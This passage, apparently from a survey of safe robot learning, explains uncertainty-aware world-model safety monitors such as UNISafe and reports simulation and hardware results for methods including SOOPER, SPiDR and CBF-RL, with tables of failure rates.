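### Monitors that learn from camera images

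Some hazards, such as a tower of blocks about to fall, are hard to describe with distances and speeds. A *world model* is a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how each action changes them. A second network learns from labelled examples which lists represent a failure. Engineers can then apply reachability analysis to the world model's predictions instead of the equations of motion.

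*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses such a monitor to stop a real robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs beforehand: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which the robot picked up the bag properly, and 150 in which it spilled sweets. The spills did little harm, but collecting 150 failures would be unacceptable if each one injured someone.

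World models can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on data from a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so a monitor that relied on this prediction would approve the drive.

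The UNISafe monitor treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree, after removing uncertainty that comes from random variation. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the monitor counts the predicted state as forbidden and steers away from it.

A statistical method called *conformal prediction* sets the threshold from recorded runs held out from the networks' training. It guarantees that most transitions in most familiar runs stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms, but not how often the monitor misses a danger. Seo and colleagues state that their system as a whole isn't guaranteed to avoid every failure.

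In one simulated test, a monitor whose world model was trained on 1,000 safe drives and no violations still recognised 95% of the states from which the car couldn't avoid the forbidden region. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Violation-free data can therefore be enough for a simple task, but the result depends heavily on the threshold.

In a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of three without toppling the top one. Each row in the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

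| Monitor | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| World model, uncertainty ignored | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, random variation included | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but still failed one time in five. The version trained only on successful runs did worse than UNISafe, so examples of failure seem to help when the task is complicated. Counting random variation as part of the uncertainty made the monitor slightly safer but much more likely to prevent the robot from finishing.

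### Trials on real machines

The experiments with RL-CBF, ISSA and UAISSA all took place in simulation, and SSAC's hardware test involved no moving vehicle. The table lists methods that researchers have tried on physical robots, including the barrier function method that Yang, Werner and colleagues used to train a humanoid.

| Method and machine | Source of the model | What ran on the machine | Trials | Safety result |
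|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER, race car | Simulator for the starting policy, then data from the car | Learning | 5 training runs | Average cost within budget throughout |
| SPiDR, race car | Randomised simulators | Finished policy | 5 | Average cost within budget |
| SPiDR, four-legged robot | Randomised simulators | Finished policy | 10 | Average cost within budget, no falls |
| UNISafe, arm playing Jenga | World model from 720 recorded runs | Monitor | 50 replayed failures | Fewer failures than when the monitor ignored uncertainty |
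| CBF-RL, humanoid | Simplified equations | Finished policy without a monitor | Demonstrations | No failure rate reported |

In SPiDR's trials, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both the race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On the car they also earned less reward than SPiDR, because they often overshot the target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. When the Go1 was trained with an established robust learning method at its default settings, it followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Ten trials without a fall are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

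When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO as the learning algorithm, again only SPiDR stayed within the limit on the real robot. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one algorithm.

For the Jenga test, the researchers recorded 150 random runs without contact, 480 successful runs and 90 failures. They then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and let the monitor intervene, a demanding test of whether it can prevent known mistakes. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull blocks carefully, while UNISafe corrected erratic movements. The monitor relies on a safe, familiar starting position and no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions.

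SOOPER's trial is the only one in the table in which the agent learned on the real machine. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second despite delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. Its starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Wendl and colleagues repeated the whole learning process with five random seeds, and the measured cost stayed within the budget each time, although such a budget still permits individual violations. They leave high-probability constraints on particular states to future work, along with learning from a single continuous run without resets.
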